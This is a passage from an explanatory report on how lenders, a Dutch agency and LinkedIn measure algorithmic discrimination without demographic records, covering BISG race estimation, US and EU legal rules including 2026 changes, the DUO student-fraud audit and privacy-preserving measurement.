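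BISG starts with the racial make-up of everyone who has the applicant's surname, according to the census. It then adjusts those figures using the applicant's address:

P(race | surname, area) is proportional to P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The last term is the share of a racial group's national population that lives in the applicant's area. Suppose there are only two groups, A and B.

| | Group A | Group B |
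|---|---|---|
| Share of people with this surname who belong to the group | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Share of the group's members who live in this area | 0.0001 | 0.0003 |
| The two multiplied together | 0.00006 | 0.00012 |
| Estimated probability | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The analyst divides each product by the sum of the products, 0.00018, to get the last row. The surname alone suggested that the applicant was in A, but members of B are three times as likely as members of A to live in this area, which reverses the estimate.

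The area can count as evidence for B even if most of its residents are in A. If A has 100 million members nationally and B has 20 million, the area has 10,000 residents from A and 6,000 from B. An analyst who multiplied the surname figures by these local shares (62.5% and 37.5%) would wrongly put the probability of A at 71% instead of 33%. The surname figures already reflect A's larger size, and the local shares would count it again.

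### How the estimates go wrong

The formula assumes that, within each racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This isn't always true, since relatives and recent immigrants often live near each other. Some people also take a spouse's surname, and some surnames are too rare to appear in the census list. Many Black and white Americans share surnames, so the method relies heavily on address to tell them apart and often misclassifies Black people who live in mostly white areas.

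These errors can distort an audit in either direction. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants and the same approval rates as the employer in the earlier example, 50% for group A and 35% for group B. Of the 300 applicants in B, 200 live in areas where B is concentrated, and the lender approves 60 of them. It approves 45 of the 100 who live elsewhere. An analyst assigns everyone to their most probable group, which mislabels only those 100 people, as A. The approval rates are then 30% for people labelled B and 49% for those labelled A, so the measured ratio is 0.61, while the true ratio is 0.70. Errors like this can produce the exaggerated disparities that Chen and colleagues reported.

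The analyst could use the probabilities as weights instead of giving each applicant a single label, but this can hide a disparity even if every probability is correct. Suppose 300 applicants all have the probabilities in the table, and 100 of them are in A and 200 in B. The lender approves 60 people in A (60%) and 80 in B (40%). The analyst counts every applicant as one-third A and two-thirds B, so both groups appear to have the same approval rate, 47%. A real lender's applicants have many different surnames and addresses, so the analyst would still detect gaps between areas, but could miss unequal treatment within them.

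### What the tests involve

Everyone Black and colleagues interviewed at a lender covered by these laws described a team responsible for preventing discrimination, a finding for which the researchers cite seven people. Many lenders first rated each model's risk, then did the most thorough testing on models that directly affect customers, such as those that approve or price loans.

Staff usually began with the model's variables. Some lenders kept lists of red variables that modellers couldn't use, yellow ones that needed more analysis, and green ones that had a clear link to creditworthiness. For the riskiest models, lenders also compared results between groups, often using the ratio of their approval rates, a measure employers also use.

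One lawyer described a less demanding test. The lender compared the model's predicted default rates for each group with the group's past default rates, and considered the model low-risk if the predicted gap between groups was no wider than the past gap. If 5% of white borrowers and 10% of Black borrowers had defaulted in the past, a model that predicted the same rates would pass, even if it approved very few Black applicants.

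Lenders with a testing procedure didn't always test every model. Another lawyer's employer often skipped the statistical test for models that used ordinary credit data, because it was confident it could justify them as common practice. Both lawyers worked at lenders subject to fair lending law, so testing could differ considerably even among supervised companies.

Even when a lender had demographic data, the people building the model often couldn't see it. Many lenders gave access only to a separate testing team, to keep race from being used in a model. In some cases the modellers couldn't see the test results either. One engineer said that after a bad result, modellers would learn that they had to change the model but not how. Some interviewees had left their jobs over this separation.

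One lender gave its modellers a tool that roughly estimated a model's bias without revealing anyone's race. The lender limited how often they could use it, because a modeller who ran it 150 times with small changes might be able to work out the demographic information.

If a model had a disparate impact, many lenders looked for a "less discriminatory algorithm", meaning one that performs about as well but has a smaller disparity. Most interviewees described removing one variable at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of alternatives and choosing the fairest one that performed within 1–2% of the original.

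Executives could still reject the fairer model. One interviewee described modellers whose original model scored 0.5 on a measure of how well it separated people who default from those who repay. Some of them wouldn't accept an alternative that scored 0.49. Many interviewees also said that much of the work was preparing documents to justify a disparity to regulators, rather than reducing the disparity.

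### What lenders still can't measure

BISG estimates only race and ethnicity. Black and colleagues report that lenders often lack data on sex, national origin and disability. One interviewee said disability was "much, much more difficult to collect data on". An engineer said lenders mostly tested for disparities by race and sex, presumably by estimating sex from first names when they had no record of it. The engineer added that lenders weren't very interested in testing for other characteristics because regulators seemed satisfied.

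Black and colleagues also argue that BISG gives lenders a perverse incentive not to ask applicants their race. A lender that runs a self-test has to explain the question to applicants, deal with low response rates and store sensitive answers. A lender that uses BISG needs only names, addresses and free census data, and regulators have accepted the results. The argument is plausible, but BISG can't be the only reason lenders lack this data. Regulation B restricted these questions decades before the CFPB published its white paper, and lenders were nervous about asking anyway.

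### Whether supervision explains the testing

Lenders outside the mortgage business lack much the same demographic data as the technology companies Andrus and colleagues studied, yet they test for racial disparities. Black and colleagues' interviewees attributed this testing mainly to regulators. A lawyer at one lender said that without the legal risk "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the company worried more about examinations than lawsuits. Another lawyer said that testing without a legal requirement could increase a company's legal risk, which product managers at technology companies also feared.

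Lenders differ from technology companies in other ways that could explain why they test for discrimination. They know their customers' legal names and home addresses, which BISG requires, while the hiring team that built the "SETHtimator" had only names and rough locations from IP addresses. A loan is also a clear benefit that a lender either grants or refuses, so approval rates are an obvious measure to compare across groups, whereas a search engine has no obvious equivalent. Banks already employ people to check models for financial risk, who could also check them for discrimination.

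Insurance is a good test of these explanations, because insurers have their customers' names and addresses and make financial decisions. One interviewee hadn't seen regular testing for bias in insurance and thought insurers would do it only if someone required it. US states supervise insurers, so if this one person's account is typical, supervision isn't enough unless the supervisor asks about discrimination.

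The engineer's account of what lenders test for also supports the regulatory explanation. The same lenders, with the same staff and customers, tested for race but ignored other legally protected characteristics. Regulators' expectations may explain the difference, but so may the lack of a method like BISG for estimating disability.

Hiring is a partial counterexample, since the US hiring practitioners in Andrus and colleagues' study checked the four-fifths rule even though the EEOC doesn't routinely inspect employers. The threat of lawsuits, official record-keeping guidelines and a simple threshold may together have been enough to prompt these checks.

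Supervision was probably a major reason lenders tested for discrimination, but it worked partly because they had an inexpensive way to estimate race that regulators accepted. A company that knew only its users' email addresses might be unable to meet the same demands from examiners, even if it wanted to.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The interviews took place before the federal government withdrew much of this supervision. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to use disparate impact as little as possible. That June, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop looking for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Proposes Gutting Fair Lending Enforcement Standards*. The CFPB closed the parts of its open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, according to its *Fair Lending Report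 of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*.

The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", under which a neutral lending policy could be unlawful because of its results. The new version states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise this test. Lenders still may not discriminate intentionally, including by deliberately using a proxy for race. The agency published the final rule on April 22, 2026, with an effective date of July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's review, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

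The legal dispute is about whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers unintended effects. The CFPB points out in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) that the act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics, but doesn't mention the effects of a lender's actions. The Supreme Court relied on wording about effects when it found that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB also worries that lenders might consider race when setting policies to avoid liability for disparities.

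Opponents replied that the Supreme Court had used the phrase "on the basis of" when describing disparate impact in employment. They also cited a 1976 Senate report that allowed courts to consider the effects of a lender's practices. Under the act, courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when awarding punitive damages, and opponents took this to imply that some violations are unintentional. One federal appeals court has held that the act covers disparate impact, and two others have assumed so without deciding. The CFPB can change its regulation, but courts will decide whether the act itself covers disparate impact.

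On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development groups sued in federal court in Massachusetts to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second lawsuit against the rule. As of early December 2026, the rule was in force and no decision had been reported in either case.

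Lenders can still face claims of disparate impact under other laws. The Fair Housing Act continues to apply to mortgages, and states including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey recognise such claims in lending, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, as Romero (2026) reports in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*.

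One commenter on the CFPB's proposal predicted that banks would keep their testing programmes because states and private plaintiffs could still sue them. Black and colleagues' interviews give some reason to doubt this, since interviewees said examinations motivated them much more than lawsuits did. Any decline in testing may take time to appear. Regulators schedule fair lending examinations up to a year in advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bank Regulator Stops Hunting for Unintentional Bias Under Trump*.

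The 2026 rule on disparate impact doesn't remove the restrictions on asking applicants their race, so most non-mortgage lenders will still lack data on race, and they now have less reason to estimate it. Some commenters asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could still lawfully use proxies such as BISG to check their own compliance. If lenders stop testing, that will be stronger evidence than the interviews that supervision matters, because lenders will still have the same names, addresses and census data to estimate race.

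## Whether European law forbids what practitioners say it forbids

US credit rules do prohibit car lenders from asking most applicants their race. Elsewhere, practitioners more often blame privacy law, especially the EU's GDPR. Whether they are right depends on the characteristic and the country, and also on the date, because the EU changed the relevant law in July 2026.

### What Article 9 bans

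Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from collecting or using "special category" data unless an exception applies. The ban covers data about a person's race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone.

EU directives forbid discrimination on six grounds. Four of these are also special category data under Article 9 of the GDPR, according to *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2025): disability, religion or belief, racial or ethnic origin, and sexual orientation. Age and gender normally are not. An employer comparing approval rates for men and women must still follow the GDPR's general rules, such as having a lawful basis and collecting only the data it needs, but Article 9 does not prohibit the comparison.

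The ban is partly meant to prevent discrimination, since an employer that doesn't know applicants' ethnicity can't deliberately reject them for it. But as with the five-year employment rule, a model can disadvantage an ethnic group without using ethnicity, which is indirect discrimination under EU law. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that an organisation is liable for indirect discrimination even if it didn't know about it, unless it can objectively justify the practice. An employer can therefore be liable for a disparity between ethnic groups that it may not be allowed to measure.

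Guessing people's ethnic origin probably does not avoid the ban in Article 9 of the GDPR, because the article covers data "revealing" ethnic origin and a tool like the "SETHtimator" is designed to reveal it.

### Whether the existing exceptions were enough

In *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence* (2023), van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius asked whether the GDPR needed a new exception for fairness audits. They sorted the existing exceptions into consent and those that depend on another EU or national law.

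The GDPR requires people to give consent freely, but job applicants may fear that refusing to answer will count against them. Van Bekkum concludes that in many situations an organisation can't obtain valid consent, and that the GDPR then effectively bans the audit. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) similarly says that the conditions for using special category data will probably be met only rarely in hiring.

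The phrase "many situations" allows for exceptions. In the arrangement that He and colleagues tested, candidates give their data to a third party after the hiring decision. Their consent is easier to defend as freely given because refusing can no longer affect whether they get the job.

An employer might also argue that it has a legal duty not to discriminate and needs ethnicity data to fulfil it. Article 9 has exceptions for employment law and for substantial public interest, but both require a law that authorises the use of the data, and a ban on discrimination doesn't obviously do so. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) found no specific EU-level exemption for detecting bias, and van Bekkum knew of no national law in Europe that provided one for AI.

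The UK has such a law. It kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, but its Data Protection Act 2018 lets organisations use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data to make decisions about a particular person. The provision covers equality monitoring in general, and it fits an audit of a hiring model well.

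A British employer also needs a lawful basis under Article 6, which applies to all personal data. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Special category data and bias monitoring under the new EU AI Act*, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, considers the basis for tasks in the public interest likely to be relevant only to public authorities that use AI to deliver public services. This does not bar a private employer from using the data, but it would have to rely on another basis, such as its legitimate interests.

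In 2021, a lawyer who told a hiring team that the GDPR ruled out ethnicity data would have been wrong in London and mostly right in Amsterdam.

A separate dispute was whether the EU should create an exception. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius noted two arguments in favour: an exception would let organisations test for discrimination, and it would suit a policy of preventing discrimination at the design stage. The arguments against it are much the same as those Andrus and Villeneuve made about collecting demographic data in general.

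### The AI Act's exception

The EU did create an exception in Article 10(5) of its 2024 AI Act, which allowed "providers" of "high-risk" AI systems to use special category data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a "deployer" uses the system. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education, law enforcement and essential services.

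The provider had to meet six conditions, and *On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) stresses that all of them had to hold at once:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
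- Only authorised people have access, and the provider documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The provider deletes the data after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
- The provider's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The exception didn't cover deployers, so an employer that bought a hiring model couldn't rely on it. *It's complicated* (2025) notes that it also left out every system that was not high-risk. Van Bekkum gives the example of Breeze, a Dutch dating app that the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights said in 2023 could, and must, adjust its algorithm to prevent discrimination. Dating apps aren't on the high-risk list, so the exception didn't allow Breeze to collect the data it needed to measure the bias it had to correct.

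Van Bekkum also reads the exception as limited to bias in the datasets used to train, validate and test a system. On this reading, a provider could not use it to look for bias that arises only when a customer applies the model in a new setting.

Nobody relied on Article 10(5), because the EU deleted it six days before it was due to start applying on August 2, 2026.

### What the digital omnibus changed

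In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" to simplify EU technology law. It came in two parts, one for the AI Act and one for the GDPR and other data rules, and only the first has become law.

The Commission wanted the AI Act to let providers and deployers of all AI systems and models use special category data to counter bias, according to a Council of the EU document. It also wanted to lower the test for doing so from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". The EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the "strictly necessary" test and limiting the exception to cases where the possible harm from bias is serious enough, Mondaq reports. The legislators accepted the wider scope but restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

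The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, replaces Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a.

| | Article 10(5), as passed in 2024 | Article 4a, since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Providers and deployers of other systems | No | Yes |
| Test | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
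| Six conditions | Yes | Yes, for everyone |

For the newly included organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Breeze should now qualify. These organisations may test for bias, but Article 4a does not require them to.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their datasets for bias, starting on December 2, 2027 for recruitment systems. Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applies, so providers of recruitment systems may use the data more than 16 months before they must look for bias.

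The second part of the omnibus was still a proposal in early December 2026. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, announced its position on October 21 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

This part would also amend Article 9 of the GDPR, but the change would do little to help auditors. According to another Council of the EU document, the Commission's new exception would cover organisations that don't aim to process special category data but still find some in the data they use for AI. It would not cover an employer that asks applicants their ethnicity, because that employer aims to process the data.

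### One employer's request for ethnicity data

A legal team may refuse a request for data because of a prohibition (the law forbids the plan), uncertainty (competent lawyers could disagree about whether the plan is lawful) or caution (the law allows the plan, but the organisation refuses anyway).

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants is Dutch, bought its hiring model from a vendor, and wants ethnicity data to compare approval rates. In 2021 the law came close to prohibiting this, and the employer's lawyers would have had good grounds to refuse. It was doubtful that job applicants could give valid consent, and no Dutch or EU law clearly authorised the audit.

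In December 2026 the same employer is a deployer of a high-risk system, so Article 4a applies to it. It would be wrong to say that the GDPR simply forbids the audit, because whether the audit is lawful now depends on the details of the plan.

| The employer's plan | Obstacle if the lawyers refuse |
|---|---|
| Keep ethnicity records after the audit for use in marketing | Prohibition |
| Link ethnicity to each applicant's file when anonymous totals might be enough | Uncertainty |
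| Give the records to an outside auditor | Uncertainty |
| Compare approval rates for men and women | Caution, if Article 9 is the reason |

The uncertainty about linked records comes from the words "strictly necessary". Van Bekkum interprets them through rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a measure is necessary only if it is the least intrusive way to achieve the aim. The employer could send one anonymous form to the 455 approved applicants and another to the 545 it rejected, each asking only for ethnicity. If everyone answered, the totals would give the ratio of 0.70 without linking ethnicity to names. A regulator could then say that linked records were unnecessary.

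But the employer couldn't use those totals to find out why the gap exists. To test whether the five-year employment rule explains it, the employer would have to compare ethnicity with individual work histories. That is a reasonable argument for linked records, but the employer would be making it without knowing whether a regulator would agree.

An outside auditor raises a different problem, because no "other parties" may have access to the data. It is unclear whether a contractor who works only on the employer's instructions counts as another party. In the third-party schemes that researchers favour, a research centre that collects applicants' ethnicity itself would probably still need their consent, because it is neither a provider nor a deployer.

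The employer may have wider permission to check the model's decisions than the vendor that built it. Article 4a still ties providers of high-risk systems to the duty to examine datasets, so van Bekkum's narrow reading may still apply to them. The wording for deployers has no such link.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) observes that providers have to interpret much of this law themselves and face severe penalties for breaking it. An employer that audits its model therefore risks a fine for collecting data unlawfully, on top of the lawsuits that product managers at technology companies already feared. Lawyers who advise against an audit for these reasons may be serving their client well, but they are weighing risks, and a modeller could easily remember their advice later as a legal ban.

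### What "the law stops us" is evidence of

When practitioners say the law stops them, that is good evidence of why their team gave up. But the team may have expected a refusal and never asked a lawyer to examine the plan. Whether the practitioners are right about the law depends on the case.

Practitioners who said European law forbade collecting demographic data were often right about ethnicity data in EU hiring before July 2026. They were usually wrong about age or gender if they meant Article 9 of the GDPR. The GDPR generally doesn't cover an American company's dealings with American applicants, so much of what Andrus and colleagues' mostly US-based interviewees described was caution rather than something the GDPR required.

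Article 4a removes much of the prohibition for European companies, but it leaves several uncertainties and gives a cautious company no new reason to start testing. If European practitioners still report in a few years that the law stops them from using ethnicity data, uncertainty and caution will be the likelier explanations. Researchers couldn't distinguish prohibition, uncertainty and caution using a questionnaire with a single box for "legal restrictions". They would need to ask which characteristic the team wanted to use, in which country and year, and whether anyone had asked a lawyer about the plan.

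## Two organisations that measured fairness without demographic records

Legal uncertainty and caution do not stop every organisation from measuring fairness. Auditors measured whether a Dutch government algorithm disadvantaged students with a migration background, and LinkedIn measures racial disparities among its American members. Neither the auditors nor LinkedIn had a usable record of each person's demographic group.

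### How the Dutch agency scored students

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, pays a larger grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used an algorithm to help decide whose address to check. DutchNews.nl (2024) reports that officials visited almost 27,000 students in that period and accused almost 10,000 of them of fraud.

The algorithm was a fixed set of rules. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces them in full. Students generally got more points the younger they were and the closer they lived to their parents. Some got extra points based on their registration history. DUO then multiplied the total by a factor for type of education, from 0.8 for university to 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses. A score of 60 or more meant high risk.

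For example, a 19-year-old who lives 7 kilometres from their parents gets 65 points. That becomes 65 × 1.2 = 78, which is high risk, if the student is on a basic vocational course, but 65 × 0.8 = 52, which isn't, if the student is at university. Staff went through the students in order of score and chose by hand whom to visit.

The rules did not use migration background, and DUO had no figures on it. In this case, a student has a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe.

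### How the statistics office filled the gap

Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that nobody evaluated the checks for years. The first evidence came from journalists who spoke to 32 lawyers of accused students, according to DutchNews.nl's *Privacy watchdog investigates alleged student finance body bias* (2023). Students with a migration background were involved in 98% of the court cases. The minister later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that DUO had to stop using the risk model as soon as the story appeared in June 2023.

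The early evidence relied on surnames and personal assessments, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024). The accounting firm PwC then compared the checks with migration statistics for whole postcodes, but could not establish with certainty that DUO had treated similar cases the same way.

The government apologised for indirect discrimination in March 2024, before anyone had direct figures. Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, produced them in May. DUO supplied its student records, and the office returned only totals for 1,401 groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten and with the smallest groups left out. This arrangement resembles the trusted third party that Veale and Binns proposed in 2017.

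Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that DUO had asked to investigate, analyses these totals in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024). In 2014, students with a non-European migration background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to get a high-risk score. They were 6.2 times as likely to be on the list that staff selected for home visits, and 3.0 times as likely to get a visit that found no misuse.

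### How the clustering tool works

Most organisations can't ask a statistics office for such totals. Holstege and colleagues therefore went back to the 2014 data to test what an auditor could have found without the totals. Their tool looks for groups with unusual results without using demographic data, much as Veale and Binns had suggested. It needs only the students' other characteristics and the result being compared, which here was whether the algorithm classed a student as high risk.

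The researchers left out 34,050 students whom the algorithm had not scored, usually because the distance to their parents was unknown. With the other 214,599, the tool worked as follows:

1. It put all the students in one cluster.
2. It picked the cluster with the most mixed results. For a yes-or-no result, that is the cluster whose high-risk share is closest to half.
3. It split that cluster in two by grouping students with similar education, age and distance from their parents. The split itself ignored the risk scores.
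4. It kept the split if both new clusters were large enough.
5. It returned to step 2 until it could make no more acceptable splits.

Any search for the most unusual cluster will find one, even if the differences are pure chance. In simulations where every group had the same average result, the researchers still found gaps when they used the same data to form the clusters and measure the differences, but the gaps disappeared on fresh data. For the real audit, they formed clusters with 80% of the students and tested the differences on the remaining 20%. They also used a stricter threshold for significance because they were testing several clusters.

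| Cluster | Students | High risk | Non-European migration background (estimate) | Typical students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | 3% | 10% | University students living far from their parents |
| 2 | 123,203 | 19% | 17% | Students in higher professional education |
| 3 | 35,042 | 50% | 41% | Vocational students living close to their parents |

The fourth column shows the researchers' check on the result, an estimate of the share of students in each cluster with a non-European background. The tool never used migration background, and the researchers made the estimate afterwards from the statistics office's figures for each combination of education, age and distance. The cluster with the most high-risk students also had the largest estimated share. The 2019 data gave two clusters and a similar pattern. In one cluster, 17% of students were high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European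 background. In the other, the figures were 46% and 36%.

### What the clusters could not show

The tool found a group of vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone still had to suspect that this was related to migration, and then find figures to test the suspicion. In this case the seven researchers already knew the answer, and all of them had also worked for Algorithm Audit, which develops the tool.

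The clusters also correspond only loosely to the groups that matter legally. By the estimates in the table, about two-thirds of the students with a non-European background were outside cluster 3. An analyst who used those estimates and assumed that everyone in a cluster had the same chance of a high-risk score would calculate a high-risk rate of 28% for students with a non-European background and 18% for everyone else, a ratio of about 1.5. The direct figures gave a ratio of 2.0. The comparison is rough, because the direct figures leave out students with a European migration background, but the clusters seem to have hidden part of the gap.

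The result also depends on the settings. In an earlier run with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit also got three clusters, but the worst one consisted entirely of students on higher vocational courses. An auditor relying on that run could have overlooked students on the lowest vocational courses, who had the highest education factor and often had a non-European background.

It is hard to say how much the tool added here, because anyone who read DUO's scoring table could see that it gave high scores to vocational students living near their parents. Algorithm Audit points out that the tool found similar groups without access to the rules. That would be more useful with a complicated model that nobody can read.

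The clustering also covered only the algorithm's scores, and much of the disparity arose later. Among students with a high-risk score, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those with a non-European background as those of Dutch origin. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, but suggests that work instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for example because staff did not visit student houses.

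Holstege and colleagues say that the tool can't establish unlawful discrimination by itself, because experts have to judge whether a difference is justified. The official totals only partly answer that question. By Algorithm Audit's figures, officials found misuse in about 60% of their visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of their visits to others. This doesn't show that misuse was more common in the first group, because staff chose whom to visit and some findings were wrong (students won one in four court cases). Random checks could show whether it was more common, but DUO's samples were too small.

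According to Computable, the Dutch data protection authority concluded that DUO's criteria had no objective justification. In October 2024 a court excluded the evidence in one student's case because DUO had obtained it through discriminatory selection, according to the government letter *Vervolgstappen controle uitwonendenbeurs*.

### How LinkedIn estimates race

LinkedIn uses AI to recommend jobs, rank content and help recruiters search for candidates. About 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity in a voluntary survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tests its systems for racial disparities anyway. All the researchers worked at LinkedIn.

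The survey answers alone would be misleading because the people who answer are evidently not typical. In an internal analysis, about 35% of white members and 33% of Black members who answered held senior jobs, compared with an estimated 23% and 22% in a random sample of US members.

LinkedIn therefore estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes with BISG, the method lenders use, and combines the estimates with the survey answers. It gives each member a probability for each of six groups instead of a single label, and uses them as weights when it compares groups.

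### How LinkedIn protects the estimates

*Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes a design meant to ensure that LinkedIn creates the estimates only when it runs a test, never stores them on disk and reveals only totals. The work is split between the responsible AI team, which has the race probabilities, and the product team, which has the records of how its system treated each member.

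Before a test, the responsible AI team randomly changes about 5% of the survey answers, so anyone who later worked out a member's apparent answer couldn't be certain it was the real one. This is a form of differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect individuals. The team also lowers very high probabilities slightly, so nobody can tell a survey answer from a confident BISG estimate.

The teams then have to match their records without showing each other who is in them. Each team encrypts the member IDs with its own secret key, and applying the two keys in either order gives the same result. A member therefore has the same doubly encrypted ID in both datasets. Once the records are matched, the responsible AI team deletes the IDs.

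The product team encrypts its results with additive homomorphic encryption, which lets someone add numbers without being able to read them. The responsible AI team weights these encrypted results by the race probabilities and adds them up for each group. The product team can decrypt the totals but never sees anyone's race probabilities.

Suppose the employer in the earlier example used this system, and the weighted totals for group B were 105 approvals and 300 applicants. The first team would multiply both totals by the same random number, say 7. The second team would decrypt 735 and 2,100, divide them and get the correct approval rate of 35%, without learning either original total.

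These steps limit what LinkedIn's staff can see, but they can't stop LinkedIn from estimating members' race for another purpose, because it holds their names and locations. Rules on legal approval and minimum group sizes are meant to prevent misuse.

### What LinkedIn found and what error remained

Osoba and colleagues report tests of two systems, the first of which ranks members. The researchers compared people in neighbouring places on its lists and checked whether the lower-ranked person turned out to be the better match. If this happened regularly when the lower-ranked person was Black, Hispanic or Native American, the system would be ranking those groups too low. They found no significant sign of this in the top six places.

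The second system recommends items, apparently jobs, to members. The researchers compared the quality of the recommendations that each of the six groups received and found no significant differences. LinkedIn reports such results to its internal AI governance process. Because both systems passed, these cases don't show what the company does when a system fails.

The researchers also checked the encrypted calculation on artificial data with known answers, and it was correct to within 0.0003, which shows that the encryption doesn't distort the arithmetic. The artificial data used random probabilities, so this check didn't test whether the race estimates are right.

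The race estimates are the weaker part. As in lending, weighting by probabilities can hide a disparity, especially when many members' names and locations fit several groups. LinkedIn has not adjusted BISG to its own members, and it could compare the estimates only with answers from the unrepresentative 6%. Its reported margins of error cover sampling variation but not errors in the race estimates.

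LinkedIn's criterion is also lenient because it counts a disparity only when the groups' margins of error don't overlap. Two margins can overlap slightly even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant. The results therefore make a large disparity less likely, but they are weak evidence that there is no disparity.

In the recommendation test, every group scored below 80% of the average for the full test population. This is possible because the full population includes people LinkedIn had to leave out of the comparison, such as members abroad and residents of some states with strict privacy laws. The test compares only the remaining groups with each other, so its result may not apply to everyone who uses the system.

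### How the cases compare with the interviews

Andrus and colleagues found that practitioners outside lending rarely inferred people's race, and the hiring team in Holstein and colleagues' study abandoned its tool. LinkedIn is an exception, and Osoba and colleagues mention two more. Meta uses BISG to check how it delivers advertisements, and Airbnb had an outside partner estimate race to study whose bookings hosts accept. All three companies are very large, so inference could still be rare elsewhere.

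LinkedIn's design addresses some of the interviewees' worries. One legal worker feared that users who asked for their records would learn that the company had guessed their race. A company that deletes its estimates after each test has much less to disclose. LinkedIn rejected two other approaches before it reached this design, and someone who interviewed the team at that stage would have heard about failed attempts. One was a statistical correction of the survey answers, which gave the right direction for a disparity but did not reliably give its size. The other was a plan to store altered survey answers.

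The Dutch auditors didn't infer any student's background, so their case doesn't contradict the interviews. But it suggests one reason interviews can miss the problem. A researcher who spoke to DUO's staff in 2016 might have heard nothing about missing demographic data, because nobody was evaluating the checks. Yet the statistics office produced figures for 2014 ten years later, so DUO seems to have gone without the data mainly because it had no reason to ask for it.

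### What made the measurements possible

In the Netherlands, that reason was outside pressure from journalists, parliament and a minister, who demanded answers. LinkedIn cites its own commitment to treat members fairly. It may also have had regulators or critics in mind, but it mentions no scandal or legal order in its account.

Both attempts relied on government statistics. Statistics Netherlands could link students to their own and their parents' countries of birth, and LinkedIn used US census tables of surnames and places. Osoba and colleagues doubt that their method would transfer easily to the EU, where countries collect different data and don't agree on which ethnic categories matter. The Dutch categories also have a limit, because they classify the grandchildren of immigrants as Dutch.

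Having data on many people also helped. Holstege and colleagues used figures for 160 combinations of education, age and distance. If the employer with 1,000 applicants divided them as finely, each combination would average about six people, and the statistics office doesn't publish results for groups that small. A small employer could ask for broader totals, but it would learn less about which of its rules caused a gap.

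Specialist staff mattered most at LinkedIn, where AI, privacy and legal teams worked together. Osoba and colleagues say that testing and debugging the system cost at least ten times as much as it would for a comparable system run by a single team. DUO brought in outsiders, who used a free clustering tool that has a version for people who can't program. DUO's approach looks more realistic than LinkedIn's for most organisations, if a statistics office is willing to help.

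Published successes are a selected sample. LinkedIn's staff chose to describe a system that works and two tests that found little bias. A company that found a large disparity would have good reason not to publish it, given the fear of lawsuits that practitioners described. DUO's unfavourable results came out only after journalists reported the problem and the minister, partly at parliament's request, ordered an outside investigation. The hiring team that abandoned its tool published nothing about it, and the tool's failure is known only because someone interviewed a member of the team.

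## How far the studies can be trusted to describe ordinary practice

Missing demographic data may be more or less common than it appears in these studies, because companies choose which audits to publish and practitioners choose whether to talk to researchers.

### Who agrees to take part

People answer surveys more readily when the topic interests them, according to *The presentation of a web survey*. Someone who has tried and failed to get demographic data is probably more interested in a study of fairness than someone who has never looked for any.

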